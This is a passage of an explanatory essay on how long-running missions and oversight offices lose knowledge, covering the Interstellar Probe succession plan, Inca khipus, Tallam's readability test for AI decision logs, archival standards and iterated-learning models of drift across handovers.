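Vertesi recommends keeping informal material, including stories about the spacecraft, as well as technical reports and diagrams. She gives the example of an instrument with a peculiar flutter. People on the team know how and why it happens, and a story about it may survive even if nobody thinks to put it in a report. Choosing a format for these records is also difficult. At a workshop, a younger member of Mandt's group suggested podcasts and an older one preferred videos, but both formats could be obsolete before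 the mission ends.

Vertesi also recommends rituals, which can be as modest as letting junior members ask the first questions at meetings. One team on Europa Clipper, a mission to a moon of Jupiter, marks the yearly change of working-group leaders by handing over a large bone in front of a monolith, as a joke about the film *2001*. Such rituals may help keep people attached to the mission and make giving up a post seem normal, though they pass on no technical information and Eos cites no measurement of either effect.

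In their 2021 plan, McNutt and colleagues turn this advice into a ten-year leadership cycle. The first PIs would see the instruments built and launched. In year 11, their deputies would replace them and new deputies would fill the vacant posts, while the former PIs stayed on the team as emeritus members. Leadership would change four times in 50 years. On a 300-year mission, the same cycle would need 29 handovers.

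The plan also includes a mission librarian, who would keep the engineering records searchable and usable for new people, while staff moved files to new formats as old ones became obsolete. The mission would keep at least two working simulators, with spare parts, so that newcomers could learn by practice as well as by reading. If the probe learned, the simulators, like any copy on Earth, would diverge from it unless staff kept updating them from its reports.

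These proposals come from *The Interstellar Probe Study* (2020), a wider lifetime study that covers the reliability of the spacecraft, the stability of the ground system and its organisations, and the "human element". McNutt and colleagues conclude that spacecraft tend to last a very long time once they get through the first phase of operations. They are less sure about particular parts. Manufacturers' tests suit long missions, but engineers can't yet extrapolate them to 50 years, and the electronics industry increasingly designs consumer components to last two to five years.

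In *Challenges and strategies for supporting a very-long-duration mission*, Fountain, Krimigis and Vertesi (2021) drew lessons for Interstellar Probe from Voyager, the Saturn orbiter Cassini and the Pluto flyby mission New Horizons. They used research on tacit knowledge, repair work and continuity of management to study these missions, and they recommend that planners design a mission, including its team, for a long life from the start. Their agreement with the lifetime study adds little independent support because Fountain and Vertesi also worked on that study.

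### Whether fixed terms would stifle a mission

Some scientists doubt that so much structure would help a project. Slava Turyshev of JPL leads a proposal to send a spacecraft at least 550 au from the Sun, where the Sun's gravity could act as a lens for viewing distant planets. He told Eos that such projects keep evolving and depend on excited people with a common goal, so he doesn't want to constrain them with "too rigid a structure". A mission that followed its founders' procedures for 50 years might miss better ideas, and talented people might not want to join it.

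McNutt and colleagues reply, drawing on the sociology of organisations, that personal leadership rarely outlives the leader, while an organisation with defined roles can replace people and carry on. Regular turnover also brings in new ideas. Under their plan, new leaders would have real authority over how to run and maintain an instrument. The rules would set when a post changes hands and how its holder is trained, but later scientists would be free to choose what to study.

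This answers part of the objection well. Turyshev was speaking about a project still in design, when a team can change almost anything. After launch, the hardware is out of reach, and a team gains more from knowing exactly how it works. But a ten-year limit would have made Stone give up his post in the 1980s, and the Voyager team would have lost his leadership for most of the mission. With fixed terms, a team loses some experience early but gets to practice handovers while its former leaders are still around to correct mistakes. That could be a bad trade for a 20-year mission. It looks much better for a 50-year mission, and a 300-year mission can't avoid handovers.

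The historical evidence for the plan is weaker than the argument for it. McNutt and colleagues point to voyages by national navies and trading companies, including James Cook's expeditions for the Royal Navy and the Chinese Treasure Fleet under Zheng He. Those institutions lasted for generations, but each voyage took only a few years, so the crews never had to pass on an understanding of a single machine that no one could reach. A well-organised team can also lose its sponsor. The Treasure Fleet's voyages stopped in the 1430s after the Ming court turned against them, and McNutt and colleagues warn that the US Congress allocates money on a far shorter cycle than an interstellar mission would need.

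Interstellar Probe is still a proposal and does not yet have that sponsor. The study was meant to inform the decadal survey, in which US space scientists set priorities for the next ten years. The survey, published in December 2024, recommended two other large missions: a constellation of satellites around Earth and a spacecraft to orbit over the Sun's poles. *Interstellar Probe*, a conference abstract from 2021, reports that the study team had already begun mentoring and promoting its younger staff. However, nobody has tried the full succession plan on a spacecraft in flight.

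## Why can records survive when nobody can read them?

The Inca empire, which ruled much of western South America from about 1400 to 1532, kept its accounts on sets of knotted cords called khipus. Specialists known as khipukamayuqs made and read them. Medrano (2021), in *Knot Just Numbers*, counts at least 1,386 khipus in museums and private collections. Scholars can read the numbers on most khipus of the Inca type but very little else, because the people who could read the rest died without passing on the skill.

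A khipu has a thick main cord with anywhere from one to more than a thousand thinner cords hanging from it. On each hanging cord, the position of a knot gives its place value, with the largest values nearest the main cord. A cord for 2,035 has two simple knots in the thousands position, a gap in the hundreds to show zero, three simple knots in the tens, and a long knot with five turns in the units. A 1 in the units is shown by a figure-eight knot.

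The historian Leland Locke worked this system out in 1912 without a living teacher. On one khipu, some cords held the totals of others, so he could check his reading by adding the numbers up. Medrano and Khosla, in *How Can Data Science Contribute to Understanding the Khipu Code?*, later searched 650 khipus by computer for nine arithmetic patterns, most of them sums, and found at least one pattern in 74 per cent of the khipus. They also used sums to show that two fragments in a Berlin museum belonged together. Some matches in such a large search could be due to chance, but the totals have clearly helped people who never met a khipukamayuq. A long-lived AI system could include similar totals in its reports with little extra work, and a later reader could use them to test a guess about the format.

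Researchers can follow the arithmetic in a record without knowing what the numbers were for. At Inkawasi, an Inca storage site on the Peruvian coast, archaeologists found khipus lying with chilli peppers, black beans and peanuts. On one khipu, groups of three cords record subtractions such as 206 − 15 = 191, and the number subtracted is always 15. The setting suggests that the khipu recorded goods arriving at the store. But Medrano reports that scholars disagree about the 15, which could be a tax or seed that officials set aside for planting.

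Khipus also vary in their colours, the twist of their cords and how each cord joins the main one, and scholars have proposed meanings for some of these features. The anthropologist Sabine Hyland studied khipus from a modern village and linked one colour pattern to records of individuals and another to totals. According to Medrano, her proposal has held up fairly well across hundreds of other khipus. Hyland has also proposed a phonetic reading of what may be family names on the khipus of another village, Collata. Discover's *Untangling the Ancient Inca Code of Strings* quotes an outside scholar who thinks the idea needs more khipus to support it.

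The best way to decode these features would be to find a khipu and a written version of the same record. Medrano and Gary Urton may have found such a pair in 2018, when they matched six khipus from Peru's Santa Valley to a Spanish tribute census of 1670. They argued that the way a cord joins the main cord shows which half of the community a taxpayer belonged to. In *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, Contreras (2026) counted the cords again and found the same pattern. She points out that she used the same transcriptions, so her count doesn't independently confirm it.

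### How copies of the cords mislead

Most scholars who study khipus work from databases, and a cataloguer who doesn't know which details matter may leave out an important one. In *Knot Tricks*, FitzPatrick (2026) re-examined a khipu whose catalogue entry listed 13 figure-eight knots. At least 11 were a different knot that looks almost the same but has an extra turn. Nobody knows whether the extra turn meant anything, and anyone who relied on the catalogue wouldn't have known it was there.

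Contreras shows how gaps in a catalogue can look like facts about its subject. She used machine learning to group 619 khipus by structure, which produced three groups. She found that these mainly reflected how cataloguers had recorded the twist of the cords, although an earlier version of her paper had read such groups as differences in the khipus themselves. One group had no recorded twist, and in another most cords were marked "unspecified". A simple rule based only on which details were missing predicted a khipu's group 91 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for always guessing the largest group.

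She also trained a program to recognise khipus labelled "Inka Late Horizon", the period of the empire. It found 14 of the 18, but it had learned to spot incomplete records, because those 14 were exactly the ones whose database entries contained no knots or colours. She is an independent researcher and her paper is a preprint, but she has released her code and exclusion lists for others to check.

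An analyst studying a seabed network's logs in year 200 could make the same mistake. If the network stopped recording battery temperature in year 80, a program might divide the network's history into two eras of behaviour even though only the logging had changed. Better AI readers might avoid this, but they too would need to know that the logging had changed.

### How the readers disappeared

Khipus remained in use long after the Spanish conquest. Colonial officials often asked a cord-keeper to read a khipu aloud, while an interpreter translated and a scribe wrote it down. Many of these transcripts survive. In one from the 1560s, the cord-keepers distinguished goods they had delivered to Spanish visitors from goods the visitors had stolen. Medrano says it is unclear how the cords showed the difference. The scribes didn't need to record how to read the cords, because they could always ask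 a cord-keeper.

The village of Tupicocha, in the mountains east of Lima, still keeps its khipus and brings them out for ceremonies. McDowell's review of *The Cord Keepers*, a book by the anthropologist Frank Salomon, reports that the last competent local readers disappeared in the early 20th century. One villager had memorised much of what his grandfather, a khipu master, told him, but apparently nobody alive can read the cords. Villagers have also developed a way to tell fortunes from how the cords fall. This would worry an overseer, because a community can keep its records carefully and give them a new meaning without recovering the old one.

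In 1921, after officials had neglected their duties, another Peruvian village, San Pedro de Casta, wrote down what everyone had to do at the yearly ceremony of cleaning the irrigation canals. The village recorded attendance and work at the cleaning on khipu boards, which had a coloured cord threaded through a hole beside each person's name. Hyland, Bennison and Hyland (2022), in *Khipus, Khipu Boards, and Sacred Texts*, report that the village still treats the book as sacred, and that one resident told them it contained everything a person would need to know. The book describes how people used the boards, but not what the knots and colours meant.

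Whoever wrote the manual was probably writing for people who already knew the code. The villagers stopped using the boards in the 1950s, and Hyland and colleagues couldn't find one in Casta. Some of the clearest explanations of khipu boards come from outsiders. In 1863, the US ambassador to Ecuador watched an official use one there and wrote that a knot hanging outside the board meant its owner had missed a religious lesson. He recorded the rule because it was new to him.

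### Tallam's test for records of AI decisions

Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, argues that records of AI systems could also outlast people's ability to read them. A single action may now involve several models, a search tool, a set of permissions and a person who approves the result, each leaving a separate log. An organisation could keep every log and still lose the ability to tell which entries belong to one decision and who was responsible for it. Tallam calls this the khipu problem, and says that organisations should preserve the ability to interpret their logs as well as the logs themselves.

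She treats each decision as an "episode", a limited stretch of coordinated activity that leads to an outcome that matters. She writes an episode as a list of eight parts:

e = ⟨i, q, a, b, s, ρ, o, T⟩

The last part, T, is the set of surviving traces, such as logs and approvals. An episode scores 1 on Tallam's test if a reader can recover the other seven parts from T without relying on "tacit local memory", meaning what people in the original office happened to know. The episode fails if even one of the seven is missing.

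The table applies the test to the year-60 log entry "station 14 moved to class C after review", which an overseer on the 300-year mission opened in year 190. The other details are invented.

| Part of the episode | What the overseer needs to recover | What she finds in year 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (i) | Which events belong to this decision | A job number links the move to three inspections |
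| Requester (q) | Who the system was acting for | The maintenance office |
| Authority (a) | Who or what had the right to approve the move | Only the words "after review" |
| Boundary (b) | What the system was allowed to see and do | A permission code, B4, that no surviving document explains |
| Evidence in scope (s) | What the system used, what it could have used, and what it couldn't reach | A list of the readings it used, and nothing else |
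| Software lineage (ρ) | Which versions of the software ran | Version 31, of which a copy survives |
| Outcome (o) | What the decision changed | The station entered class C, but the manual of classes is gone |
| Traces (T) | The material for recovering the other parts | The log, the readings and the codes |

The overseer can recover the identity, the requester and the software lineage but not the other four parts, so the episode scores 0. It would also have scored 0 if she had lost only the manual, or if she had recovered nothing. An office that used the test should therefore note which parts failed, since a lost manual may be much easier to replace than the meaning of a permission code.

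Passing requires all seven parts to be recoverable. If each part independently had a 95 per cent chance of being recoverable, all seven would be recoverable in only about 70 per cent of episodes. In practice the failures would not be independent, because losing one code book could make thousands of decisions unreadable at once. An office should therefore protect shared manuals and code lists more carefully than any single log.

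### Missing, ambiguous and unreadable evidence

Tallam separates three problems that an office might otherwise lump together as uncertainty, because each calls for a different response.

Evidence is missing when the overseer knows what kind of record she needs but doesn't have it, as with the manual of classes. She can search for another copy, ask other offices, or give a less confident answer.

Evidence is ambiguous when the record exists but people can reasonably disagree about what it means. For example, "after review" could refer to a person's review or to an automatic check. Tallam recommends further review, a way to challenge the interpretation, and a record of any disagreement. Similarly, scholars can read the number 15 on the Inkawasi khipu but have sensible competing explanations for it.

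Structurally unreadable evidence is worse. Suppose the network had run dozens of programs at once and reused its job numbers. The overseer might have thousands of entries from the right week but no way to tell which ones concerned station 14, and she couldn't name a document that would settle the question. Some features of khipus may be unreadable in this way, since Medrano warns that certain variations could be the habits of individual makers and carry no information.

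Tallam recommends blocking an unreadable action, limiting what the system may do, or refusing to treat the outcome as settled. For a decision made 130 years ago, only the last is possible. The overseer could, for example, forbid the system from using the move of station 14 as a precedent. For new decisions, Tallam wants systems to stop or restrict important actions if they can't keep a full enough record for later readers.

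Like any automatic stop, that rule would be dangerous for a machine that can't safely pause. Tallam allows for this to some extent, because she doesn't require every partly readable action to stop. But somebody would have to decide in advance which actions could go ahead without a readable record, and explain that decision to later overseers.

Tallam works at a company, KamiwazaAI, and her paper is a conceptual preprint with no experiments. She doesn't try the test on real logs or measure whether it helps readers reach better judgements, and she relies on six of her own unpublished manuscripts for many of the details. Her list gives useful questions to ask about a record, but we don't know how many organisations would fail the test today or how quickly their records become unreadable.

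The comparison with khipus has limits too. Spanish authorities suppressed the craft after 1583, whereas an oversight office would normally want its readers to succeed. Much of an AI system's record would also be in ordinary language, which would be far easier for a later reader to interpret than coloured cords. But people can confidently misread ordinary words, and Tallam's test alone wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the office redefined class C in year 85 and only the newer manual survived, our overseer would fill in the "outcome" row wrongly and believe she had recovered it. Somebody would need to check her answer against another source.

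### Knowledge that never reached the record

Some of the knowledge needed to interpret records is never archived. People leave out what seems obvious, as the villagers of Casta probably did with their code. Voyager's engineers wrote down decisions but not the thinking behind them. Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) that a software designer's intentions are often available only as "oral history within a project". Shaw adds that documents go out of date quickly and engineers change jobs often, so this oral history is gradually lost.

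Later engineers can still study the code, but they may not learn from it why it was designed that way. Shaw describes 2026 research in which AI tools largely recovered the structure of programs from their code, but largely failed to recover the ideas that had led designers to that structure.

Other knowledge is hard to put into words. Shaw visited a chemical plant that had just brought all its readings together in a central control room. The managers found this gave them less control than they expected. As experienced operators walked around the plant, they had been noticing trouble early from a new smell, a change in a sound or a whiff of oil. They no longer got these warnings in the control room, even though they had more data.

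The operators' skill was tacit knowledge, and a written list of smells and sounds would have captured only part of it. A new operator would also have to learn which faint smell mattered on a particular day, probably by walking around with an experienced one. The plant's operators could still go back to the floor, but the overseers of a probe could never walk around it, so they would have to learn such judgements from its data or from a replica on Earth.

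People can also depend on something without anyone knowing that it matters. Shaw retells the experience of an engineer whose software measured silicon wafers in a semiconductor factory and collected some data only for its own use. When he changed what it collected, other teams complained because their programs had come to rely on that data. He couldn't have documented their dependence because he didn't know about it.

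Fixing a fault can cause trouble in the same way. Suppose a temperature sensor has read 2°C too high since year 40, and another program has learned to subtract 2°C. If engineers correct the sensor in year 90, the program's readings will be 2°C too low. Even a complete and accurate manual for the sensor would not warn them of this. They could find the dependence only by testing the whole system or by watching what happened after the repair.

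Shaw's examples are anecdotes from a lecture, so we can't use them to estimate how much knowledge a typical organisation loses, but they show why keeping every document wouldn't be enough. An office could reduce the first problem by asking people to record their reasons, but the plant operators need practice to keep their skill, and finding a hidden dependence requires testing.

### Where an archive's explanations end

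The Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a standard for archivists, deals with part of this problem. It starts from the idea that stored data need "representation information", which is whatever a reader needs to make sense of them. That information may itself need explaining, so an archive can end up with a chain of explanations.

A file from the seabed network might contain the line "14, 17.3, C". The reader needs a note about the format to turn the stored bits into letters and numbers, and a guide to the columns to learn that 14 is the station, 17.3 is the water temperature in degrees Celsius, and C is the class. According to a manual, class C stations need "storm correction". A reader who doesn't know what storm correction is needs another document, which may contain more terms that need explaining.

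The chain can't go on forever, so under OAIS it ends at something already known to the "designated community", the readers the archive has named as its audience. An archive for the network's marine engineers can stop at the manual if they all learned storm correction in their training, but an archive for lawyers would have to add more.

Records can become impossible to understand when the community that reads them changes. Suppose better sensors make storm correction unnecessary in year 140, and universities stop teaching it. By year 190, the office still employs marine engineers, so the community has the same name, but none of them knows the term. The chain now ends in a phrase that nobody understands. The files have not changed, so a check for damaged data would find nothing wrong.

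Archives therefore have to keep track of what their readers know as well as the condition of their files. When shared knowledge starts to disappear, staff can write the next explanation in the chain while people still understand it. They can also convert files to newer formats or keep the old software running. During conversion, staff may merge two things that look alike but meant something different, which is the risk FitzPatrick found in the khipu catalogue. Keeping the original as well gives later readers a chance to find the mistake.

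The office also has to decide who its records are for. Tallam wants designers to think of future outsiders, such as a new team, a regulator or a court. That seems right for a 300-year mission, since everyone working on it near the end will be an outsider to the original team. But a broader audience needs longer explanations, and someone has to write and maintain them. People who keep archives for nuclear waste sites face the same choice over an even longer period.

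OAIS also helps with a difficulty in Tallam's test. She wants readers to manage without local memory, but every reader relies on some knowledge that the archive doesn't supply, at least a language and a way of writing numbers. An office can't avoid relying on this knowledge, but it can list what it assumes. The list for year 0 might include written English, decimal numbers, the Celsius scale and storm correction. Every few years, staff could ask new recruits to explain each item before any training. If several couldn't explain storm correction, staff would need to add an explanation to the archive.

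If universities dropped storm correction in year 140 and the last engineer who had used it retired in year 170, the archive's staff had 30 years to ask her about it. After that, they would have to work it out from old readings, much as Locke did with the knots, and unlike him, they might not have totals to check their answer against.

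## How fast could understanding drift over many handovers?

Forgetting what one phrase means, such as "storm correction", may do an office little harm. But more can be lost at every handover, and an office with 8-year terms has 37 handovers in 300 years. Suppose each new overseer learns 95 per cent of what the last one knew, and nobody recovers the rest. After 37 handovers, the office has about 15 per cent of its original knowledge (0.95³⁷). If each overseer learns 99 per cent, the office still has about 69 per cent.

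| Length of term | Handovers in 300 years | Left if each keeps 95% | Left if each keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 74 | 2% | 48% |
| 8 years | 37 | 15% | 69% |
| 15 years | 19 | 38% | 83% |

Longer terms look better here partly because the calculation ignores what happens between handovers. People forget things during a term, and a long-serving overseer may die before training anyone. The calculation also assumes that every handover goes equally well and that every piece of knowledge matters equally. Real losses would probably be uneven, and one handover that lost half of the office's knowledge would do as much damage as 69 handovers that each preserved 99 per cent of it.

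### What people can relearn

Lost knowledge can also come back, because overseers can read old records, question retired colleagues or study the system itself. Let K be the share of the original knowledge that an overseer holds, s the share that a handover keeps, and r the share of the missing knowledge that a successor recovers during the term. Then each handover changes K as follows:

K(next) = sK + r(1 − sK)

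If each handover preserves 95 per cent of what the office knows (s) and successors recover 10 per cent of what is missing (r), the office's knowledge (K) falls at first but levels off at about 69 per cent. After 37 handovers, the office knows about as much as it would if it had lost only 1 per cent at each handover and relearned nothing. If successors recover only 2 per cent of what is missing, K is 34 per cent at the end of the mission and still falling.

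Overseers can't relearn some knowledge this way, including much tacit knowledge. Suppose they can relearn 60 per cent of the original knowledge at the 10 per cent rate and can never relearn the other 40 per cent. The office then ends up with about 47 per cent, almost all of it the kind people can look up.

Relearning also requires new evidence. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) models a chain of learners trying to work out the truth about something, and finds that they need observations that add to what they already believe, as well as good communication. If a seabed network reported "all normal" for 50 years, its overseers could hand over their posts carefully and still learn very little about how it behaves when something goes wrong.

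### Errors that point the same way

People tend to fill the gaps left by lost knowledge with guesses, and overseers with similar backgrounds will often guess alike.

Suppose the network's builders knew that one type of pump needed inspection after every 40 days of running. If each handover randomly raised or lowered the office's figure by 2 days, the typical error after 37 handovers would be about 12 days. Several offices whose figures drifted independently could average them and get closer to 40.

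Now suppose that engineers who know only ordinary pumps would expect 100 days. Each new overseer mostly trusts the predecessor but leans slightly towards this expectation, so the new figure is 95 per cent of the old one plus 5 per cent of 100. After 37 handovers, the overseer believes the pump can run for about 91 days. Averaging across offices wouldn't help, because their figures would all have moved in the same direction. As in the simple retention model, 15 per cent of the builders' knowledge survives, but here the engineers' expectation replaces the other 85 per cent.

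*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) studies similar chains, in which each learner combines a noisy lesson with a prior expectation. It also considers a "hopping" chain, in which each newcomer learns from a randomly chosen past teacher. An office could approximate this by having recruits study the records of a random earlier overseer, with the builders among the possible choices. With the same 95 per cent weight on the lesson, the average figure after 37 handovers would be about 51 days. The improvement is large because a recruit can skip many intermediate handovers. But this assumes that recruits can understand a 200-year-old record as well as they could understand a living teacher.

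### What happened to languages in the laboratory

For nearly a century, psychologists have studied how material changes as it passes along a chain of people. *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) credits Frederic Bartlett with the first reported use of this method, in 1932. Bartlett's participants reproduced stories and pictures from memory, and each reproduction became the original for the next person. He concluded that the material gradually came to fit the participants' own biases. This was hard to verify because stories and pictures are difficult to measure and nobody had stated in advance what those biases were.

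Kirby and his co-authors used an invented "alien" language, which was easier to measure. It had a word for each of 27 pictures, which showed a square, circle or triangle in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways. The first person in each chain studied random words for 14 of the pictures and then had to name all 27. Those answers became the language for the next person, who again saw only about half of it. The first experiment had four chains of ten people. Participants tried to copy the language faithfully, and none guessed that they were learning from another participant's answers.

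The language became much easier to learn. The average copying error fell by about 0.75 between the first and last generations, on a scale from 0 (a perfect copy) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). Towards the end of some chains, people reproduced every word correctly, including words for pictures they hadn't studied. But the number of different words had fallen from 27 to between two and five. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge" and everything that spiralled was "poi", whatever its shape or colour.

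Testing a successor by comparing their answers with the predecessor's can therefore be misleading. In the experiment, such a test would have shown steady improvement while most of the original distinctions disappeared. The later participants had no sense that anything was missing. One said afterwards that "color is not important to these aliens", although the original language had a different word for every picture. An overseer could similarly conclude that the network doesn't distinguish between two kinds of alarm, when in fact earlier overseers had stopped distinguishing between them.

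In a second experiment, when a word applied to several pictures, the researchers showed it to the next learner with only one of them. The final languages kept between 12 and 23 words and still became easier to learn. In one chain, people came to build words from separate parts for colour, shape and movement. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes later work with a similar result, in which only chains whose members had to communicate kept expressive languages. An office might therefore preserve a distinction better if overseers regularly had to act on it, for example by sending different repair crews to class B and class C stations.

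The participants were students learning meaningless words in a single session, with nothing at stake, so we can't infer from these experiments how quickly a professional office would lose distinctions. But the effect doesn't seem to depend on language. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) had people recall sequences that carried no message, and passed each person's version to the next. The sequences still developed language-like patterns, which the researchers attribute to the limits of human memory.

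### When a word stays and its meaning moves

The chain that ended with "poi" for everything that spiralled also shows how a word can stay the same while its meaning changes. In the sixth generation, "poi" covered most spiralling pictures, but blue spiralling triangles and squares were "tupin" and red ones were "tupim". Two generations later, all of these were "poi". A later learner who found the sixth-generation word list would notice the unfamiliar "tupin", but would probably read "poi" in its current sense and miss that it had once excluded red and blue triangles and squares.

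Ordinary language changes too. In 1726, "computer" meant a person who did calculations. If a 300-year mission had begun that year with the rule "a computer must check every table", a modern overseer might think a machine's check was enough, although the builders would have meant that a person should do it.

*How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* argues that words and forms spread when they are easy to learn, easy to produce or useful for communication, and that people tend to replace the others. An overseer's vocabulary would face the same pressures. If staff rarely needed to distinguish "suspended" from "stopped", they might begin to use the words interchangeably. The old logs would still contain both words, but later readers would have no obvious reason to suspect that they had meant different things.

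### Why a chain can end with what people already expected

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied such chains mathematically. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule, then adopts a hypothesis at random, with chances equal to the updated probabilities. They proved that if every learner has the same prior and the chain can't get permanently stuck on one hypothesis, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain grows longer, whatever the first learner knew.

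Suppose an alarm means that the sea has changed, but most people would expect it to mean that a sensor is faulty. Before any training, new overseers assign an 80 per cent probability to a faulty sensor and 20 per cent to a change in the sea. Each then learns from one example, which matches the teacher's own belief 90 per cent of the time.

If the example points to the sea, the newcomer's probability for the sea rises from 20 to 69 per cent. If it points to the sensor, the probability falls to about 3 per cent. Putting these together, a newcomer whose teacher holds the correct belief has a 37 per cent chance of adopting the wrong one. A newcomer whose teacher is wrong has only a 9 per cent chance of adopting the correct one. If the first overseer was right, the probability that the overseer after n handovers is also right is

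0.2 + 0.8 × 0.532ⁿ

This falls from 63 per cent after one handover to 23 per cent after five. By the end of the mission it is almost exactly 20 per cent, the same as for somebody with no training.

With five examples at each handover instead of one, the probability is still 85 per cent after five handovers and 37 per cent after 37. Better teaching slows the drift a great deal, which may matter most for a mission of fixed length. But if the chain continued long enough, the probability would still fall to 20 per cent.

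People may not choose beliefs the way this result assumes. Griffiths and Kalish also consider learners who always adopt the most probable hypothesis, and find that the outcome then depends on the amount and accuracy of the teaching as well as the prior. In the one-example case above, such learners would follow whatever example they saw, and the chain would settle at 50 per cent. If they began 95 per cent sure that the sensor was at fault, no single example could change their minds, and the true explanation would be lost at the first handover.

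Some evidence suggests that knowledge passed along a chain of people drifts toward what they already expect. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites a 2007 experiment in which each person learned how one quantity depended on another, and their answers became the next person's lessons. The first lessons followed a rising line, a falling line, a curve or no pattern. Yet 28 of the 32 chains settled on a straight rising line, the relationship people find easiest to learn, usually within a few generations. Most of the other chains settled on a falling line. The paper also reports similar dynamics in learners that don't follow Bayes' rule.

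Overseers could therefore come to believe whatever is easy to believe about the system. They might assume that it is cautious for the same reasons a person would be, or that it works like the machines they use at home. Hiring more people with the same assumptions wouldn't necessarily prevent this. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (2015) models a population in which each learner has one teacher, and the average still moves to the mean of the learners' shared prior. People in year 200 would also have different assumptions from the builders, so the belief the office drifted towards would change during the mission.

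### Learning from the system as well as the teacher

In the alarm example, a newcomer learns only from cases that the teacher has already interpreted. Overseers who can observe the system for themselves have a better chance of keeping their understanding accurate.

Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, changed the theory to allow for this. They assume that a hypothesis also affects which events a learner expects to see, so the events count as evidence even before anybody has labelled them. If each learner sees a representative sample, the chain settles approximately at

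π(h) = Σ P(h | x) × Q(x)

Here π(h) is the long-run probability of hypothesis h, Q(x) is how often the set of events x occurs in the world, and P(h | x) is the probability a learner gives to h after seeing those events. The prior still affects π(h) because it is part of P(h | x), but π(h) now also depends on how often events occur in the world.

They tested this with 36 squares of different sizes and shades. For some chains the sizes fell into two clear groups, and for others the shades did. After 20 people, the words in the first kind of chain mainly distinguished large from small, and the words in the second kind mainly distinguished dark from light. Each condition had only two chains, but both pairs gave the predicted result.

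The condition that samples be representative is hard for overseers to meet, because a distant probe chooses most of what they see. If it chooses badly, Q(x) describes the probe's reports rather than its surroundings, and overseers who study the reports closely will misunderstand those surroundings.

### How many people does it take to keep a skill?

An oversight office also needs enough people to maintain its skills. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled how small groups lose skills and applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 items in their toolkit, while Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich argued that Tasmania's smaller, isolated population had been unable to maintain its more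 difficult skills.

In the model, N people all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, and the typical copy falls short by α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Copies also vary, and β measures how much. Their skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail, so a few people do better than the person they copied.

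The most skilled of N people is on average β ln N above the group's mean. When everyone copies that person, the typical copy loses α, but the long upper tail raises the average copy by 0.577β. The change in the group's mean skill per generation is therefore

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The group keeps its skill when Δz is zero or more. Setting it to zero gives ln N = α/β − 0.577, so the minimum group size is

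N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Maintaining a skill takes about 83 people when α/β is 5 and about 616 when it is 7. An office of 12 overseers could maintain only skills with a ratio of about 3 or less. With a ratio of 5, the office's mean skill would fall by 1.9β every generation.

Because the minimum depends exponentially on α/β, better teaching can help more than hiring more staff. If training reduced the ratio from 5 to 3, the minimum would fall from 83 people to about 11. Variation also helps in this model, because when someone finds a better method by luck, everyone copies that person next. An office that trained all its recruits to think alike would lose some of that advantage.

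Laboratory work gives the general idea some support. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Caldwell and Millen in which groups of four built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. The groups made progress over successive generations even as members left and newcomers joined. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared chains where each newcomer could learn from one person with chains where five newcomers could learn from five. On difficult tasks such as tying complex knots, the chains with five teachers did much better. This experiment tested access to several teachers and doesn't confirm Henrich's formula or his minimum sizes.

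Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the model as an explanation of prehistory. They show that the model's result depends on everyone copying the best person. When people copy the most common behaviour, or only a parent, group size has no such effect. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn many skills mainly from their parents. People can also make up for the loss of talented teachers by practising more, which the model does not include.

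Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the Tasmanian evidence. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were simpler to make than the baskets and bark canoes still in production when Europeans arrived. The researchers also found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of cultural complexity, and only two of these found the expected link with population size.

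These objections weaken the historical claim considerably, but they also help in designing an oversight office. A successor who learns only from the person leaving the post is like a child who copies one parent, and adding more such pairs wouldn't help. To benefit from a larger group, newcomers need access to several teachers and a way to recognise the best one. Boat-builders can see whose boats float. Overseers could judge one another by reputation for decades without finding out who understands the system, unless they compare people's predictions with what the system does. Nobody knows α or β for oversight, so the figures of 83 and 616 shouldn't be used as staffing targets.

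### How anomalies become normal

Understanding can also drift without anybody forgetting a fact, when overseers gradually change what they regard as normal. Suppose a pump's vibration rises by 2 per cent in each 8-year term. Each overseer compares it with the previous term's level and would investigate a rise of 10 per cent. Nobody investigates, although the vibration has more than doubled after 37 terms. An overseer who compared it with the original level would have investigated in the fifth term.

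A permanent baseline can also be misleading. If engineers fitted a more powerful pump in year 100, stronger vibration might be normal, so the office would have to update the baseline and record why.

Repeated anomalies can also seem safer than they are, because a long run without a disaster can easily feel like proof of safety. Suppose a strange voltage drop either is harmless or has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time, and the overseers initially think these equally likely. After 20 drops without a disaster, their estimate of the probability that the drops are dangerous should fall only from 50 to 40 per cent, because even a dangerous fault would usually cause no disaster in 20 occurrences.

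A handover can make this worse. The person who saw the first voltage drop may remember being alarmed by it. A successor who arrives after the twentieth drop finds an entry marked "known, no action needed" and has never seen the network without the fault. The successor may copy that entry accurately for the next person, so the office forgets why the fault was a concern even though its records are complete.

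### When the people and the system both change

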